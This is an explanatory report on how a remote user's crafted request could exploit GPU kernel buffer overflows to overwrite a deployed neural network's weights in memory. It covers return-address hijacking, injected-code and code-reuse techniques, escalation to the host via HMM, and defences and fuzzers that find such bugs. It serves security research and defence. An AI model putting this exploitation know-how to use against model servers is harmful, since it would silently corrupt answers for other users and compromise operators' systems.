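# Remote attacks on neural network weights in GPU memory: the threat model and its assumptions

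## What does this threat model assume about the server and the attacker?

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Organisations that offer a network to the public usually run it on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. They load the weights into the GPU's memory when the service starts and leave them there while the service handles requests from strangers. Anyone who altered the weights in that memory would change the answers that later users get, and the weight file on disk would still look normal.

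*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) describes how a remote user could attack a neural network's weights in GPU memory by sending a crafted request. Guo and colleagues carried out the attack on a test server with an NVIDIA GPU, using a bug they had planted themselves. There was little earlier research on the subject. By their account, two groups showed in 2016 that GPU programs can overrun their buffers much as ordinary programs can, but concluded that the standard ways of exploiting such errors would not work on a GPU. Park and colleagues presented the first attack on neural-network software through GPU memory in 2021. All three groups used chip designs older than Volta, the 2017 generation in which NVIDIA substantially changed its GPUs. Guo and colleagues found that the standard techniques do work on newer chips.

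How this affects a particular service depends on whether the service meets the attack's conditions. Most of these conditions, but not all, are listed in the paper's threat model.

### One request, from upload to reply

For example, a website that names the main object in a photograph might run ResNet-18, a small image classifier and one of the networks that Guo and colleagues attacked. The *resnet18* reference page for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists 11,689,512 weights in a 44.7 MB file, or about four bytes per weight. This version sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, including tench, goldfish and great white shark.

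The site's computer has an ordinary processor and a GPU, each with its own memory. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the manual for the company's GPU programming system, CUDA, calls the ordinary processor and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. The model server is the program that receives requests over the network, runs the model on them and returns the results. It reads the weights from disk and copies them into device memory when the service starts.

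A visitor now uploads a photograph of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. In Triton, NVIDIA's model server, the request arrives over HTTP or gRPC, two protocols for passing messages between programs, and goes to the scheduler for the requested model. According to NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture*, the scheduler may group the request with others into a batch before passing it to the backend, which does the computing. One batch can therefore contain pictures from several unrelated visitors.

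The photograph is far too large for the network, so the service preprocesses it first. PyTorch's standard recipe for ResNet-18 resizes the picture to 256 pixels, keeps the central 224 by 224 and rescales the colour values. With three colour values per pixel, that leaves 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, whatever the size of the original. This matters for security because only the code that handles the picture before the resizing has to cope with dimensions that a stranger chose.

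The host copies the 150,528 numbers into device memory and launches a series of GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads, often millions, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Each kernel reads some numbers, combines them with some of the weights and writes the results into a buffer, a stretch of memory that the program has set aside. The next kernel then reads those results. At the end, the buffer holds 1,000 scores, one per category. The host copies them back, and the visitor reads "great white shark".

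No kernel in this sequence has any reason to write to the weights, but very little prevents one from doing so. According to Guo and colleagues, each running GPU program has one page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical memory. Within that program, any thread of any kernel can use a buffer in the GPU's main memory until the program frees it. The weights, the visitor's photograph and all the intermediate results therefore share one address space, and they stay separate mainly because each kernel correctly calculates where its own buffer begins and ends.

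A kernel that gets that calculation wrong can write out of bounds. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines an out-of-bounds write as one past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer. The entry lists three kinds of consequence: changed memory, which may let an attacker run code; a crash; and an unexpected state in which later operations go wrong. It marks the weakness as often prevalent in C and C++, which CUDA extends. An operator would notice a crash, but the threat model is concerned with a less conspicuous outcome, in which the faulty write leads to changed weights and the server keeps answering. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the write did this by first diverting the kernel into executing other instructions.

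### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the capabilities that one assumes an attacker can use against a resource, according to RFC 3552, an Internet standards document quoted in the mailing-list post *definitions?* (2019). W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that develops web standards, defines the parts of a threat. A threat actor has goals and motives, an asset is something of value, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and an attack is the way the threat is carried out. On the photograph site, the threat actor is a visitor, the asset is the weights, the vulnerability is the bug in the kernel, and the attack is the crafted request.

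The draft also recommends recording dependency threats, which come from components that a system relies on but does not control. The draft is written for web specifications, but the category fits a model server well. Few operators write their own GPU kernels; most take them from a framework or a vendor's library, and any memory bug in that code is then present on their server.

The usual vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The scheme gives a rather odd result when applied to the attack of Guo and colleagues.

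The attack happens at deployment, when the network has finished training and is serving users. The attacker starts with what the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, and ends with model control, meaning control over the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe only two routes to model control: inserting a hidden trigger into the model, or sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many parties train one model together. They do not list a route from a query to the weights of a deployed model. This omission seems deliberate, or at least consistent with their scope, because they leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

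The attack uses a conventional software vulnerability to corrupt a machine learning model's output, so an organisation that assigns security and machine learning to different teams may miss it. A team that works through the NIST attack classes will not find it there. A team that reviews the server software will recognise an out-of-bounds write, but may rate its severity by the risk of crashes and stolen data, without considering that a classifier could keep running and give wrong results.

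The attacker's goal is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Wrong answers suggest an integrity violation, which they define as forcing a system to perform badly and to produce predictions that suit the adversary. But they define an availability breakdown as disrupting other users' timely and reliable access to the service, and they list control of a model's parameters as one way to cause it. A classifier that replies promptly with guesses fits this definition too, because users can't rely on it. The attack can therefore serve either goal, depending on whether the attacker wants particular wrong answers or just a useless service.

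The taxonomy's scale of attacker knowledge runs from white-box attackers, who know everything about the machine-learning system, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing. The attacker here is a gray-box case, between the two. The scale measures knowledge of the training data, the architecture and the parameters, but this attacker mainly needs to know the memory addresses where the server stores the weights. For example, anyone can download every weight of ResNet-18 and still not know at which addresses a given server has put them.

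### The model as Guo and colleagues state it

The victim in section 5.1 of the paper is a neural network application running on a server with a modern NVIDIA GPU. It uses the network to process requests from remote users and sends back responses. Some of the GPU kernels it uses have memory corruption bugs. The application loads the network's weights into device memory at startup and, to keep response times short, leaves them there between requests without reloading them.

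The attacker is a remote user who can send requests to this application. The attacker crafts a malicious request that exploits a buffer overflow (the most common kind of out-of-bounds write) in one of the kernels. The main aim is to alter the weights so that later requests from other users get wrong answers. The attacker knows how the weights are arranged in device memory.

Two of these four assumptions are easy to meet. Public model servers are meant to serve strangers, and NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Overview* describes remote clients requesting inference (running a trained model on new input) from any model that the server manages. Where a server runs several models in one process, the attacker might therefore use a bug in one model's code to reach another model's weights. Guo and colleagues describe keeping weights loaded as common practice. The other two assumptions, that there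 is a bug and that the attacker knows the layout, are much harder to meet, and all four must hold at once.

The experiments also depend on conditions that the formal statement leaves out. The attacker must control the size of some quantity that the faulty kernel handles. Guo and colleagues suppose a preprocessing step that takes the user's image at its original size, say 512 by 1,024 pixels, and converts it on the GPU for a network that expects 256 by 512. A service that resized every image on the host, before anything reached the GPU, would not expose that particular bug. The attacker also needs to know the address of the instructions that will do the writing, as well as the address of the weights. The victim in the experiments ran in a virtual machine under vGPU, NVIDIA's technology for giving virtual machines a share of a physical GPU, which Guo and colleagues describe as a common arrangement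 for cloud inference. This made the instructions' address easy to find, because address randomisation, which places code and data at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts, has no effect under vGPU even when the operator has switched it on.

The term "modern NVIDIA GPU" also needs a date, because the authors confirmed the underlying memory weaknesses on five GPU models from four generations, Volta to Ada Lovelace, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. They attacked neural networks on only one of the five, an A100. The five do not include any GPU from Hopper, the newer data-centre generation mentioned in their introduction.

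The table sets each assumption beside what it spares the attacker and what has to be true for it to hold.

| Assumption | What the attacker can do without | What it silently requires |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can send requests | An account on the machine, administrator's rights over the model server, physical access | The service takes input from strangers, and nothing in front of it rejects or reshapes the crafted request |
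| A GPU kernel has a memory bug | Permission to run programs on the GPU | The kernel runs for requests that the attacker can send; the triggering input survives preprocessing; the server keeps running after the faulty write |
| The attacker knows the weight layout | The training data | The attacker can work out which model and software versions the server uses; addresses are predictable from one start to the next, for the instructions as well as the weights |
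| Weights stay in device memory | Contact with the victims, or any idea of what they will ask | Later users reach the same running copy of the model before a restart or reload replaces the weights |

The second row needs a qualification, because in one of the two attacks that Guo and colleagues built, the request carries instructions that the GPU then executes, so the attacker's code does run there. The attacker still does not need permission to start a program on the GPU beforehand. A co-tenant, which is another customer or process running its own code on the same physical GPU, has that permission from the outset and so poses a different problem.

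The last row describes a limit on the damage. Busy services run many copies of a model and spread requests among them. A successful request changes the weights in only one copy, so it does not affect users whose requests go to the others. At a small site with one GPU, it affects every user because there is only one copy.

### Adversarial inputs and poisoning

Adversarial examples also arrive as requests to a working model, but they don't change its weights. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. A visitor to the photograph site might adjust the pixels in a picture of a shark, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, until the site answers "tench". If the next visitor uploads an ordinary picture of a shark, the site gives the same answer it would have given without the attack.

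Adversarial examples can harm people other than those who send them. Vassilev and colleagues cite, among other cases, stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs, a mistake that endangers people on the road. But an attacker who uses adversarial examples has to alter every input that is to be misclassified. An attacker who has changed the weights can leave, and victims will then get wrong answers for unaltered photographs.

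Query access alone permits one established kind of attack on other users, the energy-latency attack. The attacker sends inputs that take an unusual amount of computation, which slows the service and uses more electricity. Other users may wait longer for their answers, but the answers are still correct.

Poisoning resembles the memory attack more closely because it also leaves the model's weights wrong for everyone, but the attacker gets in at a different time and place. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, where an adversary inserts or modifies training data, or interferes with the model itself as a participant in federated learning or a supplier of model technology. A visitor to a website has no such access. Poisoning also leaves the fault in the weight file, so every server that loads the file has the fault, and restarting does not help. Restarting from a clean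 file does help against a change in device memory, but testing the model before release or checking the file's fingerprint before loading cannot detect that change, because it happens afterward.

The poisoner has the considerable advantage of controlling the training process. Training can give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues did not attempt anything this precise. In the more powerful of their two attacks, they overwrote weights in a network's first layer with a large value. To create a backdoor by changing weights in memory, an attacker would have to work out a suitable set of changes in advance, which would require knowing the weights' values as well as their addresses.

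## How can a request make a GPU kernel write over the weights?

Guo and colleagues planted a bug in a kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector (a list of numbers), an operation that neural networks perform constantly. The kernel splits the vector among its threads, and each thread copies its share into a private array with room for 64 numbers, without checking that the share fits. The programmer fixed that limit when writing the kernel, but the size of each share is the length of the vector divided by the number of threads, and the length of the vector depends on the size of the image that the user uploads.

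Suppose an ordinary image gives each thread 50 numbers to copy. An image with four times as many pixels gives each thread 200, unless the server also starts more threads. If the kernel doesn't check that count against the array's limit of 64, the thread copies all 200 and writes the last 136 to whatever memory follows the array. The file can be a valid image, so a check that rejects damaged files would let it through. The excess numbers come from the user's data, so the user partly controls what the thread writes there.

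Other properties of a request can cause the same mistake. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues planted a bug in PyTorch in which a kernel copies an identifier into a 16-byte buffer without checking the identifier's length. CUDA leaves such checks to the programmer. Kissner's tutorial *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) points out that neither copying data to the GPU nor the code running there checks bounds by default. This holds even if the rest of the program is in Python, which checks the bounds of its own arrays.

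The input and the weights share an address space because the network's kernels need both at once to multiply one by the other in a layer. The kernels must therefore be able to read the weights, but this doesn't require permission to write to them. The GPU's page table can mark each page of memory as read-only, but Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver left this setting off throughout, even for pages that hold program code. GPUs also have a region called constant memory that kernels can only read, but Kissner gives its size as 64 KB, and even the weights of ResNet-18 take up roughly 700 times as much.

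### Global, local and shared memory

What an overflow can reach depends on where the buffer lies. CUDA programs mostly use three kinds of memory:

- Global memory is the part that all of a program's kernels share, and it holds the weights and the uploaded image.
- Local memory belongs to a single thread and holds its stack, the working area where a function keeps its variables while it runs. Despite the name, it lies in the same device memory chips as global memory.
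- Shared memory is a small, fast store on the processor itself. The threads of one block, a group that the GPU runs together, use it to exchange data.

NVIDIA has not published how the hardware keeps these apart, so Guo and colleagues worked it out by experiment. They ran small test programs on a GeForce RTX 3080, paused them, copied the raw contents of device memory and searched the copy for patterns the programs had written. They also rebuilt the GPU's page table from the copy, using NVIDIA's public driver source code as a guide to the table's format.

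The researchers found that local memory is less private than its description suggests, because each location has two addresses. When a thread uses the ordinary address, the hardware takes the thread's identity into account, so 32 threads using the same address get 32 different values. The hardware doesn't do this for the other address, so any thread can use it to read or change another thread's stack. To confirm that both addresses lead to the same location, the researchers wrote a value through one and read it back through the other. The new value appeared only after they had accessed enough other data, which they attributed to an old copy remaining in the cache.

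Whether a bad address can reach another kind of memory also depends on the machine instruction. NVIDIA GPUs have specialised instructions for local, shared and global memory, and generic instructions that work on all three. The specialised instructions for local and shared memory use short addresses that cannot point anywhere else. The generic ones use full-length addresses, so a miscalculated address can fall in a different kind of memory. The compiler decides which to use, and most programmers never see the choice. The table lists the combinations that Guo and colleagues found.

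| Buffer that overflows | Instructions | Can it reach global memory, including the weights? | Can it reach thread stacks? | Can it reach shared memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Specialised | Yes | Any thread of the running kernel | No |
| Global | Generic | Yes | Any thread of the running kernel | Own block |
| Local | Specialised | No | Own thread only | No |
| Local | Generic | Yes | Any thread of the running kernel | Own block |
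| Shared | Specialised | No | No | Own block |
| Shared | Generic | Yes | Any thread of the running kernel | Own block |

An overflow in global memory can therefore reach the weights whichever instructions the compiler uses. The array in the planted bug is in local memory, where the compiler tends to use the specialised instructions, which would normally confine the overflow to the stack of the thread that caused it. To reach the weights from there, an attacker has to take control of what the thread executes next.

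Guo and colleagues say they cannot be certain of every detail of their account of the hardware. The effects in the table are more certain because they come from overflows that the researchers carried out.

### How an overflow diverts a kernel

When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, which is the location where it will continue once the function has finished. On an ordinary processor, this address is usually on the stack, close to the function's variables, and overwriting it is one of the oldest ways to exploit a buffer overflow.

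Guo and colleagues wrote a kernel that only called a function with a small array. They found the function's return address near the array on the thread's stack, then overflowed the array to make that address point into a different function. When the first function finished, the GPU continued executing in the other one. An overflow in global or shared memory had a similar effect.

The technique doesn't work on every function. NVIDIA's compiler keeps the return address in a register when it can. A register is a storage slot inside the processor that a memory overflow cannot overwrite. The compiler moves the address to the stack when it cannot easily keep that register free, for example because the function calls itself or has too many variables. Guo and colleagues found that this almost never happens in cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's heavily optimised libraries for linear algebra and neural networks.

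*WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a defence against this kind of diversion and examines how often real code is exposed to it. The 77 compiled CUDA files in the study contain 1,343 return instructions, but Santos-Grueiro warns against counting each one as a weakness. An attack works only if the compiler has put the return address in writable memory, the faulty write can reach it, and the function then loads the altered address and jumps to it. Some third-party files had return addresses that passed through writable memory, but Santos-Grueiro did not confirm in any of them that an attacker's data could get there and divert the program. Such cases may still exist, but the finding suggests that an attacker needs a fairly specific kind of function as well as a bug.

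Programs also store function pointers, which are addresses of functions to call later. Overwriting one diverts a kernel without involving a return address, and the bug that Roh and colleagues planted works this way. Santos-Grueiro found tables of function pointers in the device memory of several public programs, including two simulators from the US laboratory PNNL. After Santos-Grueiro corrupted a pointer in either simulator, the GPU ran code that the program should never have called at that point.

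### Protections that CPUs have and GPUs lack

Most CPU systems enforce write-xor-execute, a rule that a page of memory can be writable or executable but never both. An attacker who diverts a program therefore can't make it run instructions that were sent to the server disguised as data.

The GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested did not enforce this rule in either direction. When the researchers diverted kernels to data in global memory or on the stack, the GPU executed the data as code, though it did not do so for data in shared memory. They also changed the contents of code pages while a program was running. NVIDIA's page-table format has no setting for whether a page is executable, so the driver could not enforce the full rule. Two years later, in *WarpGuard* (a different system from Santos-Grueiro's, despite the name), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) still described NVIDIA device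 memory as having no execute-permission setting. Most of them work at NVIDIA, so it is unlikely that the earlier researchers had overlooked such a setting.

CPU compilers also commonly place a stack canary, a secret value, between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, and the program checks the value before the function returns. Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that NVIDIA had not adopted canaries on its GPUs. By 2025 it had, and *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) tested the canaries that NVIDIA's compiler inserts into GPU code.

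Researchers found that stack canaries on GPUs were weaker than those on CPUs. The compiler left some vulnerable functions without a canary. When a canary check failed, the host process kept running with the same secret canary value until it restarted. An attacker could therefore guess the value repeatedly, and on a model server each guess might be an ordinary request.

Newer CPUs also protect return addresses in hardware. Santos-Grueiro lists Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology and ARM's pointer authentication among these mechanisms, none of which covers code running on an NVIDIA GPU. These GPUs do randomise addresses, but with gaps.

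### Three ways to change a weight

#### Overwriting adjacent data

The simplest case is a buffer overflow that needs no diversion. Kissner describes an image-recognition program that loads an uploaded picture and a neural network into global memory, then runs one kernel to prepare the picture and another to classify it. If the picture overflows its buffer and the network lies next to it, picture data replaces part of the network. Kissner presents this as a diagram and an exercise for readers. The example shows that the memory model permits such an overwrite, but Kissner doesn't estimate how often a real server would place the picture buffer and the network side by side.

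In this case the attacker chooses the values written, because they are pixels, but has little control over the address, because the write starts at the end of the buffer and continues from there. It overwrites everything between the picture and the weights, which might include data the service needs to keep running. A bug that let the request set the position of a write, and not only its length, would give the attacker more freedom, since such a write can skip the memory in between.

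#### Running injected code

In the more powerful attack by Guo and colleagues, the overflow placed GPU instructions from the request on the stack and changed the return address to point at them. The GPU then executed these instructions, which wrote attacker-chosen values to attacker-chosen addresses. This controlled write works no matter how far the weights are from the faulty buffer, and it leaves the data in between intact.

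The attack depends on the missing write-xor-execute rule. Guo and colleagues overwrote weights with a large number. Most weights in a trained network are very small, so the new value was far from the originals, and accuracy fell in every network they tried.

#### Reusing existing code

An attacker can also use only instructions that are already on the GPU. In return-oriented programming, the attacker finds short fragments of existing code that end in a return instruction, then corrupts data on the stack so that the processor jumps to one fragment and returns from it into the next. Since the attacker adds no instructions, a rule against executing data does not stop the attack.

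Every server has suitable fragments, because each CUDA program loads part of NVIDIA's driver library into device memory. Guo and colleagues counted 190 return instructions in that code but only 52 usable fragments, 7 of which could corrupt memory. The fragment they chose for their attack on neural networks gave them an uncontrolled write, meaning that they could pick which weight to overwrite but the new value was whatever number was in a certain register. That number was small, close to what most of the weights already were, and the attack usually did much less damage than injected code.

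Code reuse can support arbitrary computation, so it is not inherently the weaker technique. Guo and colleagues thought their set of fragments was too limited for this. Roels and colleagues later examined a Quadro T400 (a GPU of the 2018 Turing generation) with a newer version of CUDA, and counted 380 return instructions and 278 usable fragments, only 64 of them distinct. They also found that fragments that do not load a return address from the stack can be used if they are paired with others that do. With the combined set they could load, change and store values and repeat steps under a condition, which is enough to compute anything.

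An attacker with that set should be able to choose the value as well as the address. Roels and colleagues studied computation in general, not how to lower a network's accuracy, so their work doesn't show how hard this would be in practice. But the harmless result of the code-reuse attack by Guo and colleagues depended on a single fragment, so it would be unwise for an operator to rely on it. The method of Roels and colleagues would still work if the GPU were changed to block the execution of data, because they assumed that protection from the start.

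### How views changed between 2016 and 2026

The earliest studies were less reassuring than later summaries suggest. Miele's *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* showed in 2016 that an attacker could steer a GPU program by overwriting function pointers. According to Guo and colleagues, Miele found return-oriented programming impractical on the GTX TITAN Black, a Kepler-generation card, because the card stored the return address in an unknown location. Miele also believed that code and data had separate address spaces, so a GPU could not execute data.

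Di, Sun and Chen reported in *A Study of Overflow Vulnerabilities on GPUs* (2016) that a stack overflow could affect other threads through different memory spaces, and that threads could overwrite each other's data on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Guo and colleagues later wrote that earlier work had found overflows only within a single space, a statement that needs qualifying in light of these results. Di and colleagues agreed with Miele about return addresses and injected code.

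In 2021, Park and colleagues attacked neural networks on two consumer GPUs, from the Maxwell and Pascal generations, and made predictions in the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe no better than random guessing. Like earlier researchers, they thought the return address was hidden, but they found that code pages were writable. Separating code from data would do little to stop an attacker who could rewrite the code.

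Tests by Guo and colleagues overturned the earlier conclusions about return addresses and injected code for chips from Volta to Ada Lovelace. Those conclusions may have been correct for the older cards, which Guo and colleagues did not retest. NVIDIA introduced a new instruction set with Volta, and Miele had described a call mechanism that used an instruction to save the return address in a hidden location. The question is mostly historical for anyone running a server today, but it shows how quickly a security finding about GPUs can go out of date.

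Other researchers have since reproduced the central result. Lindenmeier and colleagues repeated the diversion on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Santos-Grueiro adapted the published demonstration to an RTX 4070 laptop GPU, and the altered return address again sent execution where the tester wanted.

There is less evidence for the chips that matter most to large AI services. Santos-Grueiro ran a smaller set of tests on an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, and on two older cards. All 24 attack checks across the three cards gave the expected results, as did 208 probes of how functions store return addresses. Santos-Grueiro calls these sanity checks, not a full repetition of the main experiments. They covered corrupted return addresses and function pointers, but not running injected code or changing a network's weights.

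None of these studies tested Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The best available indication is the statement by Lindenmeier and colleagues about execute permission, which makes no exception for newer chips. *PIMROP* (November 2026), a study of code reuse on memory chips with built-in processors, also describes GPUs as open to code reuse, with no deployed defences, which is slightly too strong given the compiler's canaries. No published test shows whether these gaps remain on Blackwell, but operators have no published reason to assume that NVIDIA has closed them.

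### From GPU memory into the host

All the attacks described so far stay on the GPU. The server program has its own memory on the host, protected by the CPU. Roh and colleagues showed that a feature meant to make programming easier can break this separation.

The feature is Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a part of Linux that NVIDIA's driver supports. It lets a GPU kernel use an address in the host's memory directly, and the driver moves the page to the GPU when the kernel accesses it. Without HMM, a programmer has to copy the data to the GPU first. HMM has been on by default since version 535 of NVIDIA's open-source driver, when used with CUDA 12.2 or later and a recent enough Linux kernel, so it also affects programs whose developers never intended to use it.

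HMM gives a GPU kernel the same access to host memory as the host program has. In GHOST-ATTACK, Roh and colleagues' technique, the attacker first takes over a kernel through a memory bug, much as Guo and colleagues did. The kernel then has to locate its targets in host memory, where address randomisation should make locations unpredictable. Roh and colleagues found that NVIDIA's CUDA runtime library leaves information about the layout where a kernel can read it. The kernel uses this information to overwrite a return address or function pointer that the host program will use later, which makes the host program run code of the attacker's choice.

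They carried this out on an RTX 4060 with driver version 570, against a Python process running PyTorch with the planted bug, and could execute arbitrary commands on the victim's system. In a second demonstration they used Chrome's graphics process. Chrome doesn't accept CUDA kernels from websites, so they built the hostile kernel into the browser, which makes that result more of a warning about future features. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025.

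Besides causing wrong answers, an attacker who controls a model server's host program can read other users' requests, including data that never reaches the GPU. If the program has permission to write to the weight file, the attacker could also replace that file, and a restart would then load the altered weights instead of restoring the originals. Like the attack on the weights, this attack needs a bug in a GPU kernel that a remote user can trigger. But an operator who tolerates such a bug because they believe it puts only the GPU at risk should check whether HMM is on.

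Roh and colleagues also built a defence, SHELL, based on the observation that a kernel needs very little of the host's memory. A modified compiler works out which data the host program passes to kernels and puts it in separate blocks of memory, which the program registers with a modified GPU driver. When a kernel requests a page of host memory, the driver provides it only if it is in a registered block. The blocks are 64 KB because NVIDIA's driver moves memory in 64 KB units, and any private data in the same unit as shared data would move with it.

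SHELL blocked both demonstrations. It slowed an NVIDIA program that processes climate data by 0.9%, from 3.11 to 3.14 seconds. Each request for a page took about 12% longer, so a program that moves pages constantly might slow down more. To use SHELL, operators would have to recompile the host program and install the altered driver, which few are likely to do unless NVIDIA adopts the idea. They can instead turn HMM off and use an older system in which programmers mark shared data by hand. That presumably has little effect on a server whose software never uses HMM.

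Neither measure protects the weights. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that SHELL does not stop an attacker from exploiting a faulty kernel or running code on the GPU. Once the server has copied the weights into device memory, they count as the GPU's own data, and kernels can still write to them.

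## Do real serving systems have bugs that a remote user can reach?

Guo and colleagues planted a bug because they knew of no exploitable overflow in PyTorch or any other machine-learning framework. Finding one was not their goal, and they left the search to later research. The whole attack depends on such an overflow, and in 2024 its existence in a real framework was a reasonable but unconfirmed expectation.

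Guo and colleagues thought the frameworks' GPU code probably had exploitable memory errors because CUDA is so close to C and C++. They also cited a survey of 175 programs from 16 benchmark suites, in which the developers of clARMOR, a tool for detecting GPU buffer overflows, found 13 overflows in 7 programs. Some were very similar to the planted bug. In 2022 researchers also found an overflow in Chrome that occurs when data moves between CPU and GPU memory. A crafted web page could exploit it to escape the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer.

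All of this concerned benchmark programs, not the frameworks themselves. Benchmark programs measure speed, so their developers have less reason to handle odd inputs safely. Researchers who tested the frameworks before 2024 found GPU kernels that crashed or gave inaccurate results, but no memory error that an attacker could exploit.

A remote attacker also needs a bug that a request can trigger. Since 2024, researchers have found many more memory bugs in GPU code, but they have shown much less about which ones a remote user can trigger.

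### Memory errors in the main frameworks

*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched for bugs in the GPU code of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. GPU-Fuzz is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Guo and Zhang, who wrote the 2024 study with a third author, also worked on GPU-Fuzz.

Frameworks build neural networks from operators. One example is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. Each operator has parameters that must fit together. For a convolution, the height of the output is

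H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

where H_in is the height of the input, P is the padding at each edge, K is the size of the grid, D is the spacing between its points, and S is the stride, the distance the grid moves at each step. An input of height 128 with P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1 gives an output of height 126.

Parameters chosen at random would often break such rules, and the operator would then not run properly. Two of the researchers therefore spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 operators from the frameworks' documentation. GPU-Fuzz passes the rules to a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy all of them. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz excludes a value it just used, which pushes the solver towards unusual but valid combinations.

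The tests ran on an H100 under Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for checking a GPU program's memory accesses. They revealed 13 previously unknown bugs. Seven were memory access violations: five faulty writes, all in PyTorch, and two faulty reads. Five of the seven were silent, meaning the framework reported no error. The paper's conclusion overstates this by describing most of the 13 bugs as silent memory errors. When Li and colleagues published their results, developers had confirmed 11 of the bugs and fixed another, a faulty read.

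Three of the silent bugs wrote outside a buffer in global memory, so they might reach the weights without first diverting the kernel. This is good evidence that the kind of bug Guo and colleagues assumed does occur in a major framework. However, Li and colleagues only detected the writes and did not try to direct them at a target. They also tested PyTorch 2.3.1, from mid-2024, so some of the code may have changed since.

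Earlier tools had missed these bugs because they varied the network's structure but not its operators' parameters. Li and colleagues compared GPU-Fuzz with one such tool, NNSmith, in five four-hour runs on PyTorch. NNSmith found no memory errors, while GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 per run, presumably with many repeats of the same few faults. GPU-Fuzz covers only 13 of the hundreds of operators in a framework, so there are probably more bugs to find.

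### Bugs that only some inputs trigger

Testing GPU code is difficult because a faulty memory access often causes no crash, and the GPU may report an error long after it happened. *CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by translating GPU programs into CPU programs. Each block of GPU threads becomes a loop on one CPU thread. Global memory becomes heap memory, and shared and local memory become part of the CPU thread's stack. An overflow in the GPU program is therefore still an overflow in the CPU program, where standard CPU tools can detect it.

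A direct translation runs too slowly for fuzzing, so CuFuzz runs only representative threads where memory accesses follow a regular pattern, which made it 32 times faster on average. It also removes calculations that do not affect which addresses the program uses, for a further gain of 33%.

Singh and colleagues found 122 problems in widely used benchmark programs. They call all of them security vulnerabilities, but 67 were hangs, 40 were crashes in host code and only 15 were crashes in GPU kernels. They assumed the same kind of attacker as Guo and colleagues, but benchmark programs do not serve remote users. Their method may matter more than the count, because it lets anyone search for GPU memory bugs on an ordinary computer, which makes the search cheaper for both attackers and developers.

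*Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes SCuBA, a tool that looks for out-of-bounds accesses that happen only with particular inputs. SCuBA analyses a program without running it. It works out how the size of each buffer relates to the positions that threads access, then uses a solver to check whether any input could put a position outside the buffer. It found 30 previously unreported bugs of this kind in open-source programs and libraries. Across 20 programs, it detected 45 errors that Compute Sanitizer missed, mostly because Compute Sanitizer is a run-time tool and can only catch errors that occur during the test.

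One of their examples is a fluid simulation that always starts 256 threads in a block. Each thread reads one position in an array, but the array's size depends on two numbers that the user supplies. If the user sets both to 1, the array has 24 entries and most of the threads read past its end. Unlike the planted bug, this one is triggered by an input that is too small rather than too large, so a limit on upload size would not prevent it. In another example, a graph-processing kernel uses a position from the input file without checking that it lies inside the array.

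These bugs are closer to what a remote attacker needs, because the user's data, rather than the developer's settings, triggers them. But the two programs are a simulation and a benchmark for graph processing, and a public model server is unlikely to run either.

### Cache errors in language-model servers

Besides the weights, servers for language models keep a large KV cache in GPU memory. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The cache stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source servers, reserve one large buffer for the cache, divide the buffer into blocks and keep a table of which request uses which block. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks.

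*KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang manage this cache and found eight new ones. In one of the vLLM bugs, two requests share a block containing the opening words "It is". The server should write the second request's next word, "job", to a private block, but it moves the write position back too far and overwrites "is" in the shared block. The other request and every later request that reuses the opening then read the wrong word.

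One user's request can therefore corrupt other users' answers without changing the weights. The damage is narrower than in Guo and colleagues' attack because it affects only requests that use the corrupted block. The faulty accesses stay within the cache's own buffer, so they do not reach the weights.

A user can create some of the conditions for these bugs, for example by cancelling a request or sending it in pieces. Other conditions are options that the operator selects, such as speculative decoding, in which a quick method proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them. To exploit one of these bugs, an attacker would need a server with the right combination of options.

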